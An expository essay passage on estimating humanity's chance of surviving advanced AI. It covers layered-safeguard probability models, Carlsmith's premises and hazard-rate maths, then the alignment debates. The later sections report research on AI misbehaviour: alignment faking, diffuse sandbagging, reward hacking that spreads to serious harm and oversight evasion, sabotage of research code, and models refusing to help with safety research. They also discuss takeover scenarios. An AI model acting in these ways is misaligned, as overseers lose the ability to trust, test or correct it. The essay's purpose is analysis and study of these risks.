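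Evidence of large-scale engineering would do the opposite, making both kinds of expander plausible again. One survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that, on fairly cautious assumptions about how often civilisations get that far, this result alone raises the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy from 52 to 66 per cent. Hanson and colleagues suggest looking for long circular arcs across the sky, which should mark the borders of grabby civilisations if they change the look of their territory only slightly. Finding such arcs would also mean that these civilisations might be expanding more slowly than half the speed of light.

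Civilisations that died out would leave remains. Signals from several places that each began and then stopped within a century or two would directly support Garrett's short *L*. So would abandoned machinery around stars with no working technology.

Telescopes can't measure *s*, because an arc or a dimmed galaxy looks the same whether the civilisation behind it survived or was replaced by its AI. An object that people could examine might help tell the two apart. Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and other places where a small probe could lie undisturbed for millions of years, and expects some probes to carry genomes, embryos or cultural archives. A probe carrying its makers' embryos would suggest that whoever launched it still cared whether its makers lived. This would be only weak evidence about *s*, because an AI might keep its makers' genomes as specimens.

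## Combining the conditions into one estimate

Astronomical evidence barely constrains humanity's chance of surviving the transition, so any estimate has to be based on conditions on Earth. The result depends heavily on how those conditions combine. Suppose there are four independent safeguards, each with a 50 per cent chance of working. Humanity's chance of survival is about 94 per cent if one working safeguard is enough, and about 6 per cent if all four must work.

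### Four layers of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat their four survival stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival.
- Ban: humanity forbids the research that would make AI that powerful.
- Alignment: AI becomes that powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
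- Oversight: powerful AI systems have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The picture comes from accident research, which compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Cappelen and colleagues also compare the layers to four biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next, and four tails in a row mean destruction. The probability of destruction is therefore

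P(no plateau) × P(no ban | no plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau or ban) × P(oversight fails | the other three have failed),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The paper works this out for five imaginary forecasters. The table shows the chance that each gives to every layer, assuming that the layers before it have failed. The last column is an addition, and leaves the plateau out.

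| Forecaster | Plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Destruction with no chance of a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 | 0.24 |
| Ban fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4788 | 0.504 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6561 | 0.729 |

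Disagreements about individual layers compound when the probabilities are multiplied. The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of working, and the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. (The paper describes this as the ratio between their chances of survival, but those are 99.99 and 34.39 per cent, a ratio of about three.) One person's uncertainty can also produce a wide range. Someone who gives each layer a 5 to 25 per cent chance of working should put the probability of destruction between about 32 and 81 per cent. The paper gives 24 per cent as the lower end, but that would require each layer to have a 30 per cent chance of working.

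Cappelen and colleagues also argue that the danger is at least 5 per cent. If a plateau or a ban has at most an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight together must work more than 75 per cent of the time to keep the chance of destruction below 5 per cent. This tests whether someone's opinions are consistent, not whether they are right. A reader who believes that each layer is 90 per cent reliable can accept the model and stop worrying. Any argument against that reader has to be based on the difficulties of each layer.

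The figures also depend on the paper's lenient definition of survival. The alignment layer only requires that AI has no reason to destroy humanity. Such an AI might still permanently take over the world's governments, which counts as failure if survival includes humans keeping a say in their future. The alignment fan expects alignment to save humanity in 36 per cent of all cases. If AI permanently takes over governments in a third of those cases, the fan's probability of failure rises from 21.6 to 33.6 per cent.

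### The technical plateau after 2026

A technical plateau would be the easiest way to survive, because no one would have to act. But the plateau has to be low and very long. Cappelen and colleagues require it to rule out both a rogue AI and an AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity, over a time frame of a few thousand years.

Cappelen and colleagues mention two reasons for expecting AI progress to stall. Some researchers think that making language models larger cannot give them the ability to plan, so further progress needs a new design. Others think that developers will run out of human writing to train on, and that models learn badly from text written by other models. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such obstacles might matter for decades but hardly for millennia.

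By December 2026 both reasons looked weak even for the next few years. An AI system had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which takes planning of some kind, and it could not have copied the proof from human writing because no human had found one. AI was also writing much of the code for its own successors, an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the making of better AI. Cappelen and colleagues give recursive self-improvement as one reason to doubt a plateau.

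The best remaining argument for a plateau is that mathematics and programming are unusually easy to check. A proof checker or a set of tests can immediately show whether a model has succeeded, but nothing comparable exists for diplomacy or war, so progress might stall in those fields. However, AI could be dangerous without being good at everything. AI systems have already found critical flaws in core internet infrastructure, and Cappelen and colleagues think that millions of systems with human-level ability could destroy humanity if they were put in charge of weapons and much of the economy. A plateau would therefore have to begin almost immediately to save us.

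A probability of 0.9 for this layer is therefore very hard to defend, and 0.5 looks generous. As the last column of the table shows, removing the plateau multiplies the strong optimist's probability of destruction by ten and doubles the moderate optimist's. It hardly changes the estimates of the two fans and the pessimist, because they never relied on the plateau.

### When several things must go right

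In other models one success is not enough. The three-pillars model assumes that deploying an unaligned AI of general human-level ability means doom, which rules out being saved by oversight. Survival then rests on three pillars:

- Technical alignment: researchers learn to build AI that won't kill everyone, and can tell whether they have succeeded.
- Deployment decisions: organisations that could deploy such AI recognise when it is unsafe, and hold it back.
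- Coordination: relations between these organisations don't push any of them to deploy too early.

Humanity needs 100 points in total across the three pillars. The split could be 33, 33 and 34, or 90, 5 and 5, so great success on one pillar can make up for poor results on the others. Some progress on each is still necessary, since even a cheap and perfect alignment technique does nothing until developers adopt it. Progress on one pillar can also add points on another. A foolproof way of reading an AI's mind might be worth 60 technical points and perhaps another 60 for deployment decisions, because developers could see which systems were unsafe.

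A company could have nearly finished an aligned system when it hears, wrongly, that a rival is about to deploy its own. The chief executive might release the unfinished system, reasoning that it is more likely to be safe than the rival's, and everyone would die. Coordination would have failed even though the company had good researchers and a leader who took the danger seriously.

The points are not probabilities, but a simple probability calculation shows how much substitution between pillars matters. If each pillar independently has an even chance of holding, humanity's chance of survival is 87.5 per cent when one pillar is enough, 50 per cent when it needs any two, and 12.5 per cent when it needs all three. Humanity also doesn't need the 100 points until the critical try. Before then, weaker AI systems could speed up alignment research or frighten governments into cooperating, but they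 could equally well cause damage that makes cooperation harder.

The pillars and the layers are compatible because the pillars describe what has to happen inside the alignment layer. Engineers analyse machines in the same way, since every part in a chain has to work but only one of several backups does. If each pillar has a 70 per cent chance of holding given that the others do, and alignment needs all three, alignment works about 34 per cent of the time. Using 34 per cent instead of 50 per cent for the alignment layer raises the moderate optimist's probability of destruction from 6.25 to 8.2 per cent.

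### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind breaks the route to catastrophe into steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it would mean to gain power over people (65 per cent).
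2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power (40 per cent).
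6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95 per cent).

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives about 5 per cent. He got about 40 per cent using pessimistic values, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The argument has the same structure as the four layers. Catastrophe requires all six premises, so humanity is safe from this danger if any one of them is false. The first premise would be false if there were a plateau, the third if alignment were easy, and the fifth if oversight were good. Carlsmith's main hope for the fifth was that people would learn from smaller disasters. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign treaties, much as humanity has held back from cloning people. He warned that if AI improved very fast, there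 would be less time to learn from each failure.

Carlsmith's estimate is now out of date. Treating his first two premises as certain, and changing nothing else, doubles the result to about 10 per cent. The third and fourth premises also need revisiting, because Carlsmith was thinking of systems that might arrive at any time before 2070. If they arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had less time to solve the problems those premises describe, so their probabilities should probably rise too.

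### How the list of steps changes the answer

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each stage, and so about a 2 per cent chance overall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. By the time Yudkowsky wrote about it, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74 per cent.

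Yudkowsky identifies three errors in estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. People don't adjust each probability enough, if at all, for the earlier steps having succeeded. They forget that there may be other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a longer list gives a smaller answer. For example, five steps at 80 per cent each give 33 per cent. If the same steps are each split in two and the forecaster still gives every step 80 per cent, the answer falls to 11 per cent, even though the events being forecast are the same.

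Some people dispute that this is a fallacy. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics works was one of Yudkowsky's examples, replied that his probabilities took account of the earlier steps, and asked for more evidence that the method misleads people. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. The errors are real but avoidable. Carlsmith discussed all three and added versions of his argument with fewer premises, as well as versions that estimate the chance that humanity will be fine. He also pointed out that a short argument can leave necessary steps unstated.

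The same bias can make disaster look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many ways for something to happen can inflate its estimated probability. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10 per cent each give a 65 per cent chance of at least one. If the true figure for each is 2 per cent, that chance is only 18 per cent, but someone filling in a list may choose a higher figure because 2 per cent feels overconfident.

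Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) that there really are many ways to fail. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90 per cent. When people told him that he seemed to be predicting a narrow and peculiar kind of disaster, he answered that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival is the narrow target. His list of what has to go right covers much the same ground as the three pillars. For instance, a leading organisation needs enough time to align its system before a rival deploys one, and its managers have to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure.

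A reader posting as titotal objected that the list assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would win. If there is a 95 per cent chance that someone deploys a power-seeking AI, but only a 40 per cent chance that such an AI succeeds, the probability of ruin is 38 per cent rather than 95. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is poor and that early AI could quickly surpass it. That is a claim about oversight and needs its own probability.

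A forecaster who claims to know nothing about the threats to a civilisation must still decide which ones to list. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers *N* independent threats and treats every survival rate for each threat, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. A civilisation's chance of surviving all of them is then 2^−*N*. Humanity's chance is 50 per cent if the transition counts as one threat, but about 3 per cent if Amodei's five worries count as separate threats. Ignorance about the threats can't justify either figure, because the result depends on how they are counted.

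### Failures with a common cause

Backups reduce risk much less if the same thing can defeat all of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If whatever defeats one defeats them all, they fail together one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard would.

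Dung and Mai examined which of seven general problems could cause each of seven alignment techniques to fail. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, rests on reasoning rather than experiments. The techniques that require the fewest resources train a model on ratings from people or another AI, or on guidance from a weaker model. These share almost all their weaknesses because developers apply them within the same standard training process. Six of the seven techniques could fail if AI learns the wrong thing from its alignment training and behaves differently in unfamiliar situations.

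A less reliable safeguard that fails for different reasons can be a better addition than a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the existing safeguard. Suppose a developer's existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If a second safeguard also fails 10 per cent of the time, in exactly the same cases, the chance that both fail stays at 10 per cent. If the second instead fails 40 per cent of the time, independently of the first, that chance falls to 4 per cent.

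The most important common cause may be the competence of civilisation as a whole. Soares argues that the conditions on his list are linked because the same governments and organisations have to meet them. A civilisation that handles one of these problems badly will probably handle the others badly too. Soares takes the US government's ban on private testing early in the COVID pandemic as a bad sign.

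A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is competent, in which case each of the four layers fails with probability 0.1, and an even chance that it is incompetent, in which case each fails with probability 0.9. Seen from today, every layer fails half the time, just as it does for the moderate optimist. But the probability that all four fail is

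½ × 0.1^4 + ½ × 0.9^4 ≈ 0.33,

more than five times the 0.0625 that independent layers would give.

Correctly conditioned probabilities already include this effect. In the example, the first layer fails with probability 0.5. Its failure suggests that the world is incompetent, so the second layer fails with probability 0.82, the third with 0.89 and the fourth with 0.90. Multiplying these gives 0.33 again. The formula of Cappelen and colleagues uses these conditional probabilities, so its result needs no correction for common causes. It would be wrong to fill in the formula with four separate opinions about today's world. To estimate oversight, one has to imagine a civilisation that has failed to ban dangerous AI and failed to align it, and then ask how well that civilisation would run its monitoring.

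A common cause has the opposite effect when everything must go right. If survival needs all three pillars and each has a 50 per cent chance of holding, the chance of survival is 12.5 per cent if the pillars are independent. With the same two possible worlds, it is 36.5 per cent, because the competent world usually gets all three right. Soares writes that humanity's chance must be higher than the product of the separate chances, and that listing more problems can't lower his estimate below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He is pessimistic because he thinks that probability is small.

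Some layers may also weaken each other, and good oversight, for example, may prevent a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a city. Because the city survives, nobody is frightened enough to pass the ban on further development that would have saved everyone. A few years later, a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The three philosophers suggest that safety advocates prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since an accident does harm and might not lead to a ban.

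Links like these are a reason to be wary of estimating the total risk by multiplying a single set of factors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access hides the differences between routes to catastrophe. For example, a rogue AI needs autonomy, but a terrorist can do great harm with an AI that has very little. They recommend tracing each route separately, along with the safeguards that might block it, and then looking for weaknesses that several routes share. They don't give a probability of extinction.

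### Survival over the long run

Passing the critical try is not enough if danger continues afterwards. Let *S*(*t*) be the probability that humanity has survived until time *t*, and *h*(*t*) the hazard rate at that time. In a short interval d*t*, a fraction *h*(*t*) d*t* of the remaining probability disappears, so d*S*/d*t* = −*h*(*t*) *S*(*t*). The solution is

*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫ *h*(*t*) d*t*), with the integral running from 0 to *T*.

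The integral is the total hazard that humanity accumulates. If it grows without limit, the long-run chance of survival is zero. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough to keep the integral finite.

| Hazard rate, with *t* in years | Total over 3,000 years | Chance of surviving 3,000 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
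| 0.1% a year, constant | 3 | 5% | 0 |
| 1% a year at first, halving every decade | 0.14 | 87% | 87% |
| 1% a year at first, divided by 1 + *t*/100 | 3.4 | 3% | 0 |
| 1% a year at first, divided by (1 + *t*/100)² | 0.97 | 38% | 37% |

A world that starts with ten times the annual hazard can still be far more likely to survive if the hazard falls quickly enough. At a steady 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years. If the hazard starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, the chance is 87 per cent, and nearly all the danger is over within a century. A falling hazard may not be enough, as the third row shows. There the hazard drops to half its starting value after 100 years and to about 0.03 per cent after 3,000, but it falls so slowly that the cumulative hazard grows without limit.

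This mathematics underlies what Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the "perfection barrier". They argue that oversight has to be almost perfect to protect humanity for thousands of years, because small risks add up. To have a 95 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 years, humanity would need to keep the average hazard to about 1 in 58,000 a year. They doubt that oversight can be that reliable, because every safeguard depends on fallible parts, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch.

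Even if better AI also makes better safeguards, the argument goes, safety and danger won't improve in step, so there will be periods when a new ability has outrun the protections against it. Suppose the world is perfectly safe except for five years in every century, when the hazard is 2 per cent a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.1 per century, or 3 over thirty centuries, which again gives humanity only a 5 per cent chance of surviving.

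But the perfection barrier is weaker if the hazard is unknown. Suppose there is an even chance that oversight is sound, with no hazard, and an even chance that it is flawed, with a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year. The average hazard is still 0.1 per cent a year, but the chance of lasting 3,000 years is about 50 per cent, rather than the 5 per cent it would be if the hazard were known to be 0.1 per cent, because the risks in different years share a cause. The barrier applies in full only to dangers that remain however well people understand them. Someone who thinks humanity might solve the problem permanently should consider long survival at least as likely as that solution.

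Even slow growth in a yearly hazard can greatly shorten the time a civilisation is likely to survive. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which certain people or groups each have some chance every year of using a technology that ends it. Suppose that half of all such civilisations end within 600 years when the number of these people or groups stays constant. If the number instead grows by 1 per cent a year, half end within about 190 years. The same arithmetic would apply to any AI that gives more and more people the means to cause a catastrophe.

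### Whether growth makes survival more likely

Economists have asked whether faster technological progress raises or lowers the total hazard. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce the danger. The hazard there rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds the same amount to it every year. If the annual hazard started at zero and rose by 0.01 percentage points a year, humanity would have a 61 per cent chance of surviving one century and a 14 per cent chance of surviving two. The paper finds that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would accept very little risk of extinction in exchange for growth, however fast, unless it was unusually tolerant of risk.

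Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take a more favourable view of progress. They point out that stopping is safe only if no existing technology is dangerous. If a world with nuclear weapons stopped developing, the hazard would remain for ever and its total over time would grow without limit. Let *A* be the level of technology, *h*(*A*) the hazard at that level, and *v* the speed at which *A* rises. The total hazard on the way to a given level is the integral of *h*(*A*)/*v* over all the levels passed, so doubling the speed halves the total. Wealth may also help, because richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Risk would then rise at first and later fall, and faster growth would bring the safer period closer.

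This argument applies to state risks, not to step risks such as a dangerous experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that doing the same experiments earlier leaves the total risk unchanged, and that crowding them together can increase it if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace. The safest growth rate is then finite, but still above zero as long as there is any state risk. The critical try is a step risk, and a hurried one is probably more dangerous than a careful one, so their result gives little support for rushing towards superintelligence. Their result also concerns technology as a whole, and speeding up AI alone, without the science that would make it safe, could make things worse.

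In the 2020 version of the work, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable if growth greatly increases the danger and the returns to safety research diminish quickly. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* relays Carl Shulman's criticism that the model treats safety policy as one decision by the whole world, weighing consumption against danger. Real companies and countries compete, and one that takes a risk keeps much of the gain while everyone shares the danger. A richer world might therefore want more safety and still not get it.

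The value of surviving the present danger also depends on the risk in later centuries. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If every century carries a 20 per cent risk, humanity survives four more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk raises that average to five. The benefit becomes enormous only if the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk falls and stays low.

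### A worked estimate

The parts combine into a chain of three links: no destruction by AI during the transition, no other permanent failure during the transition, and survival afterwards. Take the alignment fan's 78.4 per cent for the first link. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance, given that success, of also avoiding an engineered plague, a permanent dictatorship and permanent rule by a gentle AI. Suppose too that the later hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade. Humanity's chance of lasting 3,000 years is then

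0.784 × 0.8 × 0.87 ≈ 54 per cent.

The 80 per cent and the later hazard are invented. The first figure also needs care, because Cappelen and colleagues meant their layers to cover thousands of years. Here the figure covers only the transition, and the last link includes any later disaster caused by AI, so that no disaster is counted twice.

The result falls to 24 per cent with the pessimist's figure for the first link and rises to 69 per cent with the strong optimist's. With the alignment fan's figure, replacing the falling hazard with a constant 0.1 per cent a year cuts the result from 54 to 3 per cent. Over 3,000 years, whether the danger fades after the transition can therefore matter more than the disagreement between the pessimist and the strong optimist. Over the next fifty years, that disagreement matters more, because a constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year takes away only 5 per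 cent of humanity's chance of survival, which depends almost entirely on the layers of protection against AI.

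## Whether AI systems can be made safe in time

Engineers can work on alignment, whereas nobody can arrange for AI progress to plateau. Alignment protects humanity if the first AI system able to take over does not try to, and if its developers can tell this before they deploy it. Developers who can recognise an unsafe system can hold it back, rather than relying on luck that the system they deploy is safe.

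How much a test helps depends on how often unsafe systems pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of the systems a company might build are safe, and that its test passes 90 per cent of those. If the test passes only 20 per cent of the unsafe ones, a system that passes is safe with a probability of

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 91 per cent.

If unsafe systems can recognise the test and 80 per cent of them pass, the figure drops to 72 per cent, which is barely better than not testing.

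The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes alignment in its summary *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) as whether a model reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set. A model that breaks a rule to finish a job falls short of this standard even if it is not trying to gain power over anyone. An incident can therefore be an alignment failure without showing whether a stronger model would try to take over.

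### Why present methods might fail

The pessimistic case begins with the fact that nobody writes a language model's goals, whereas a programmer decides what a tax calculator will do. Training repeatedly makes small changes to a network's billions of adjustable numbers, in whatever direction raises its score on the training tasks. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, and find out afterwards how the model behaves.

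Models with very different goals can earn the same score in training. A model that wants to help people scores well, and so does one that only wants a high score. A model that wants something else entirely will also score well if it understands that developers would otherwise alter it. Bensinger and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethal. It would not have to hate people to be dangerous, because almost any large goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off.

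Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, is a prominent critic of the pessimists but accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he agrees that above some level of ability, a very wide range of motives would lead an AI to do well in training, because doing well preserves its influence. He also thinks that an AI learns how the world works more reliably than it learns to be nice in general.

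A misaligned system that people can still retrain or delete may have a reason to behave well in tests, and it would lose that reason once it was able to take over. Until then, it may behave just like an aligned system. Good behaviour would then be about as likely from either kind of system, so developers would learn almost nothing from observing it. Even a system that is not plotting may stop behaving well in situations unlike those it met in training.

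Engineers normally deal with surprises of this kind by fixing whatever broke, but nobody can repair a failed critical try. In *AGI Ruin*, the essay Christiano was replying to, Yudkowsky draws an analogy with the history of neural networks. For decades, most of them used a complicated function called the sigmoid, which works badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually popularised a far simpler function that works much better. Yudkowsky suspects that alignment also has simple, robust solutions, which a textbook from the future would contain, but he fears that humanity will reach the critical try while still using the equivalent of sigmoids.

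There may also be little warning. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that a new person takes decades to raise and train, while a company can copy a trained AI as often as its computers allow. The page estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025. If a model could take over with a million copies, it would probably soon have a million. A critical try might therefore not coincide with the release of a new model. A company could test a model thoroughly, run 100,000 copies safely for months, then buy more computers and run enough copies for a takeover without realising it.

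The weakest step in this argument is from "many goals would fit the training" to "the wrong goals are very likely". How often training produces each kind of goal is an empirical question. Yudkowsky often compares training to natural selection, which produced humans who care about many things besides having children. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers deliberately shape what they train. He expects that if the smartest and friendliest people had been carefully breeding humans for friendliness, humans would be friendly up to abilities well beyond today's. He also thinks the failure of Yudkowsky's institute to solve certain alignment problems is little evidence of their difficulty, since society has put very little work into them.

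### Learning before the critical try

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with a separate claim, which Christiano rejects, that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Someone making a first parachute jump gets only one attempt, but the manufacturer has already tested the parachute by dropping hundreds of dummies. Similarly, researchers can build small models that go wrong in the ways they fear and see which remedies work. Christiano thinks this applies even to deception, which Yudkowsky expects to hide all the other problems, because people can produce it in weak models and learn to deal with it there.

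Christiano is more worried that nothing forces anyone to do this work. Companies can probably make valuable products without solving alignment, so they may press ahead until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists.

By early 2026 some researchers had become much more confident. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw no point in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

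One reason for the change is that language models learn from human writing, which gives them a fair understanding of what people value. Earlier systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing itself, had no such understanding. But a model could understand human values without sharing them, as a con artist does. Its understanding makes it easier to specify the goals it should have, but does not ensure that it adopts them.

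Another reason to think AI systems can be made safe in time is that progress has been gradual. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. Garriga-Alonso expects that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, because new models need so much capital and improve fairly slowly during training. Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger adds that researchers now test remedies on models they have deliberately trained to be misaligned, called "model organisms" after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study.

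Google's work on its Gemini models is an example of this kind of progress. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces much of Gemini's behaviour to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example answers. The team plans to intervene at that stage. Engineers in other fields also find the source of a fault, change that part and test again.

Testing an AI system differs from testing a parachute with a dummy, because the system may realise that it is in a test. Christiano sees no need for alignment to survive a sudden leap in intelligence, because developers will keep training their systems as ability rises. But even if AI improves only a little every month, what a system could get away with can still change abruptly, because there will be some month in which a takeover would first succeed. Developers can't include a real opportunity to take over the world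 in training. They can only simulate one, and the simulation is informative only if the system believes it is real.

Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, all say the hardest part is still to come. Early in 2026, Leike described the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. By December, AI had proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, so in such fields people are already overseeing systems that can do things they can't.

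### Letting AI do the research

The most popular answer to the shortage of time is to have AI do the alignment research. Christiano expects AI systems to become useful for this before they become catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time they can double the pace of AI research in general, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

In a simple model, alignment needs *A* years of work at today's pace and dangerous AI needs *C* years. If AI makes both kinds of research *m* times faster, they take *A*/*m* and *C*/*m* years, so the order stays the same but the gap between them shrinks. For example, if *A* is 6 and *C* is 8, alignment is ready two years before dangerous AI at today's pace. If research is ten times faster, it is ready only about ten weeks before, and governments and safety reviewers may not have become any faster.

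Dangerous AI could instead arrive before alignment is solved if capabilities research speeds up more than alignment research. In the same example, if capabilities research becomes ten times faster and alignment research only five times faster, dangerous AI arrives after about ten months and alignment is solved after about fourteen. This is a realistic worry because capabilities are easy to score, while no current test can establish whether a model would behave well if it could seize power.

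Christiano replies that in virtually every field it is much easier to check work than to produce it, so people could use ideas from an AI they did not fully trust. This is true in mathematics, where a proof checker can accept a correct proof whatever the motives of the system that found it. It is also true of some alignment work. If one team hides a fault in a model, everyone can see whether an AI auditor finds it. But a training method that makes a model safe could give the same results on every weaker model as one that makes it behave well only until the critical try. For work of that kind, people would have to trust the judgement of the AI doing the research.

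The AI helpers must therefore be trustworthy, at least in the work that people can't check. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* considers "diffuse sandbagging" as one route to catastrophe. A model would do slightly worse work than it could across a great deal of safety research, without any single result looking suspicious.

The UK institute has tested whether AI models sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four advanced models do such research as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, how much freedom the model had, and whether the work might lead to the model's replacement. The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage, but two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help. Both models could tell the tests from ordinary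 use when asked.

Sabotage could have turned up and did not, which is mildly good news about alignment. The result also shows that researchers can measure the open kinds of sabotage. It gives little evidence about work that is subtly worse than it should be, which nobody could confirm as sabotage anyway. An AI system that openly refuses to help is safe, but it is not much use to a plan that relies on its labour.

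The plan also needs a period in which AI can do research but cannot yet defeat its overseers. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* locates much of the dispute in this period. It argues that even on Yudkowsky's view, progress could be gradual and predictable until AI can do research on its own. The difficulty is stopping there, before that research produces something far more capable. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found that AI was automating some components of AI research, but that people were still involved and the process as a whole had not become significantly faster. The period the plan needs seemed to be just beginning, at least at Google.

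### How small faults spread

Reward hacking is already common in AI models. A model gets a high score by cheating, for instance by rewriting the tests. This is a nuisance in itself, but it would matter much more for survival if learning to cheat in small ways also made a model prone to doing serious harm.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* tests this directly. The researchers trained models on examples of cheating that did only minor harm, then gave them tasks in which cheating would do serious harm. The rate of successful cheating on those tasks rose from 28 to 78 per cent. They also trained models on tasks with no oversight, and the rate of cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 per cent. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which is a bad sign if the trend continues as models grow.

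All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the models may partly have learned how to do well at that type of puzzle. More worryingly, three models that had received no such training (Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini) each cheated successfully on more than half of the tasks that required both serious harm and evasion of oversight, so their alignment failed there without anyone trying to break it.

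In a more realistic experiment, researchers gave a model some knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from a real company's training process. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with people who had bad intentions, and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage the code. Ordinary safety training, with prompts that resembled conversations, made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in other work. The experiment shows that a narrow fault can spread, and that ordinary safety training can hide the resulting misbehaviour from conversational tests. Researchers can still catch it when they look in the right kind of task.

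### When penalties hide the evidence

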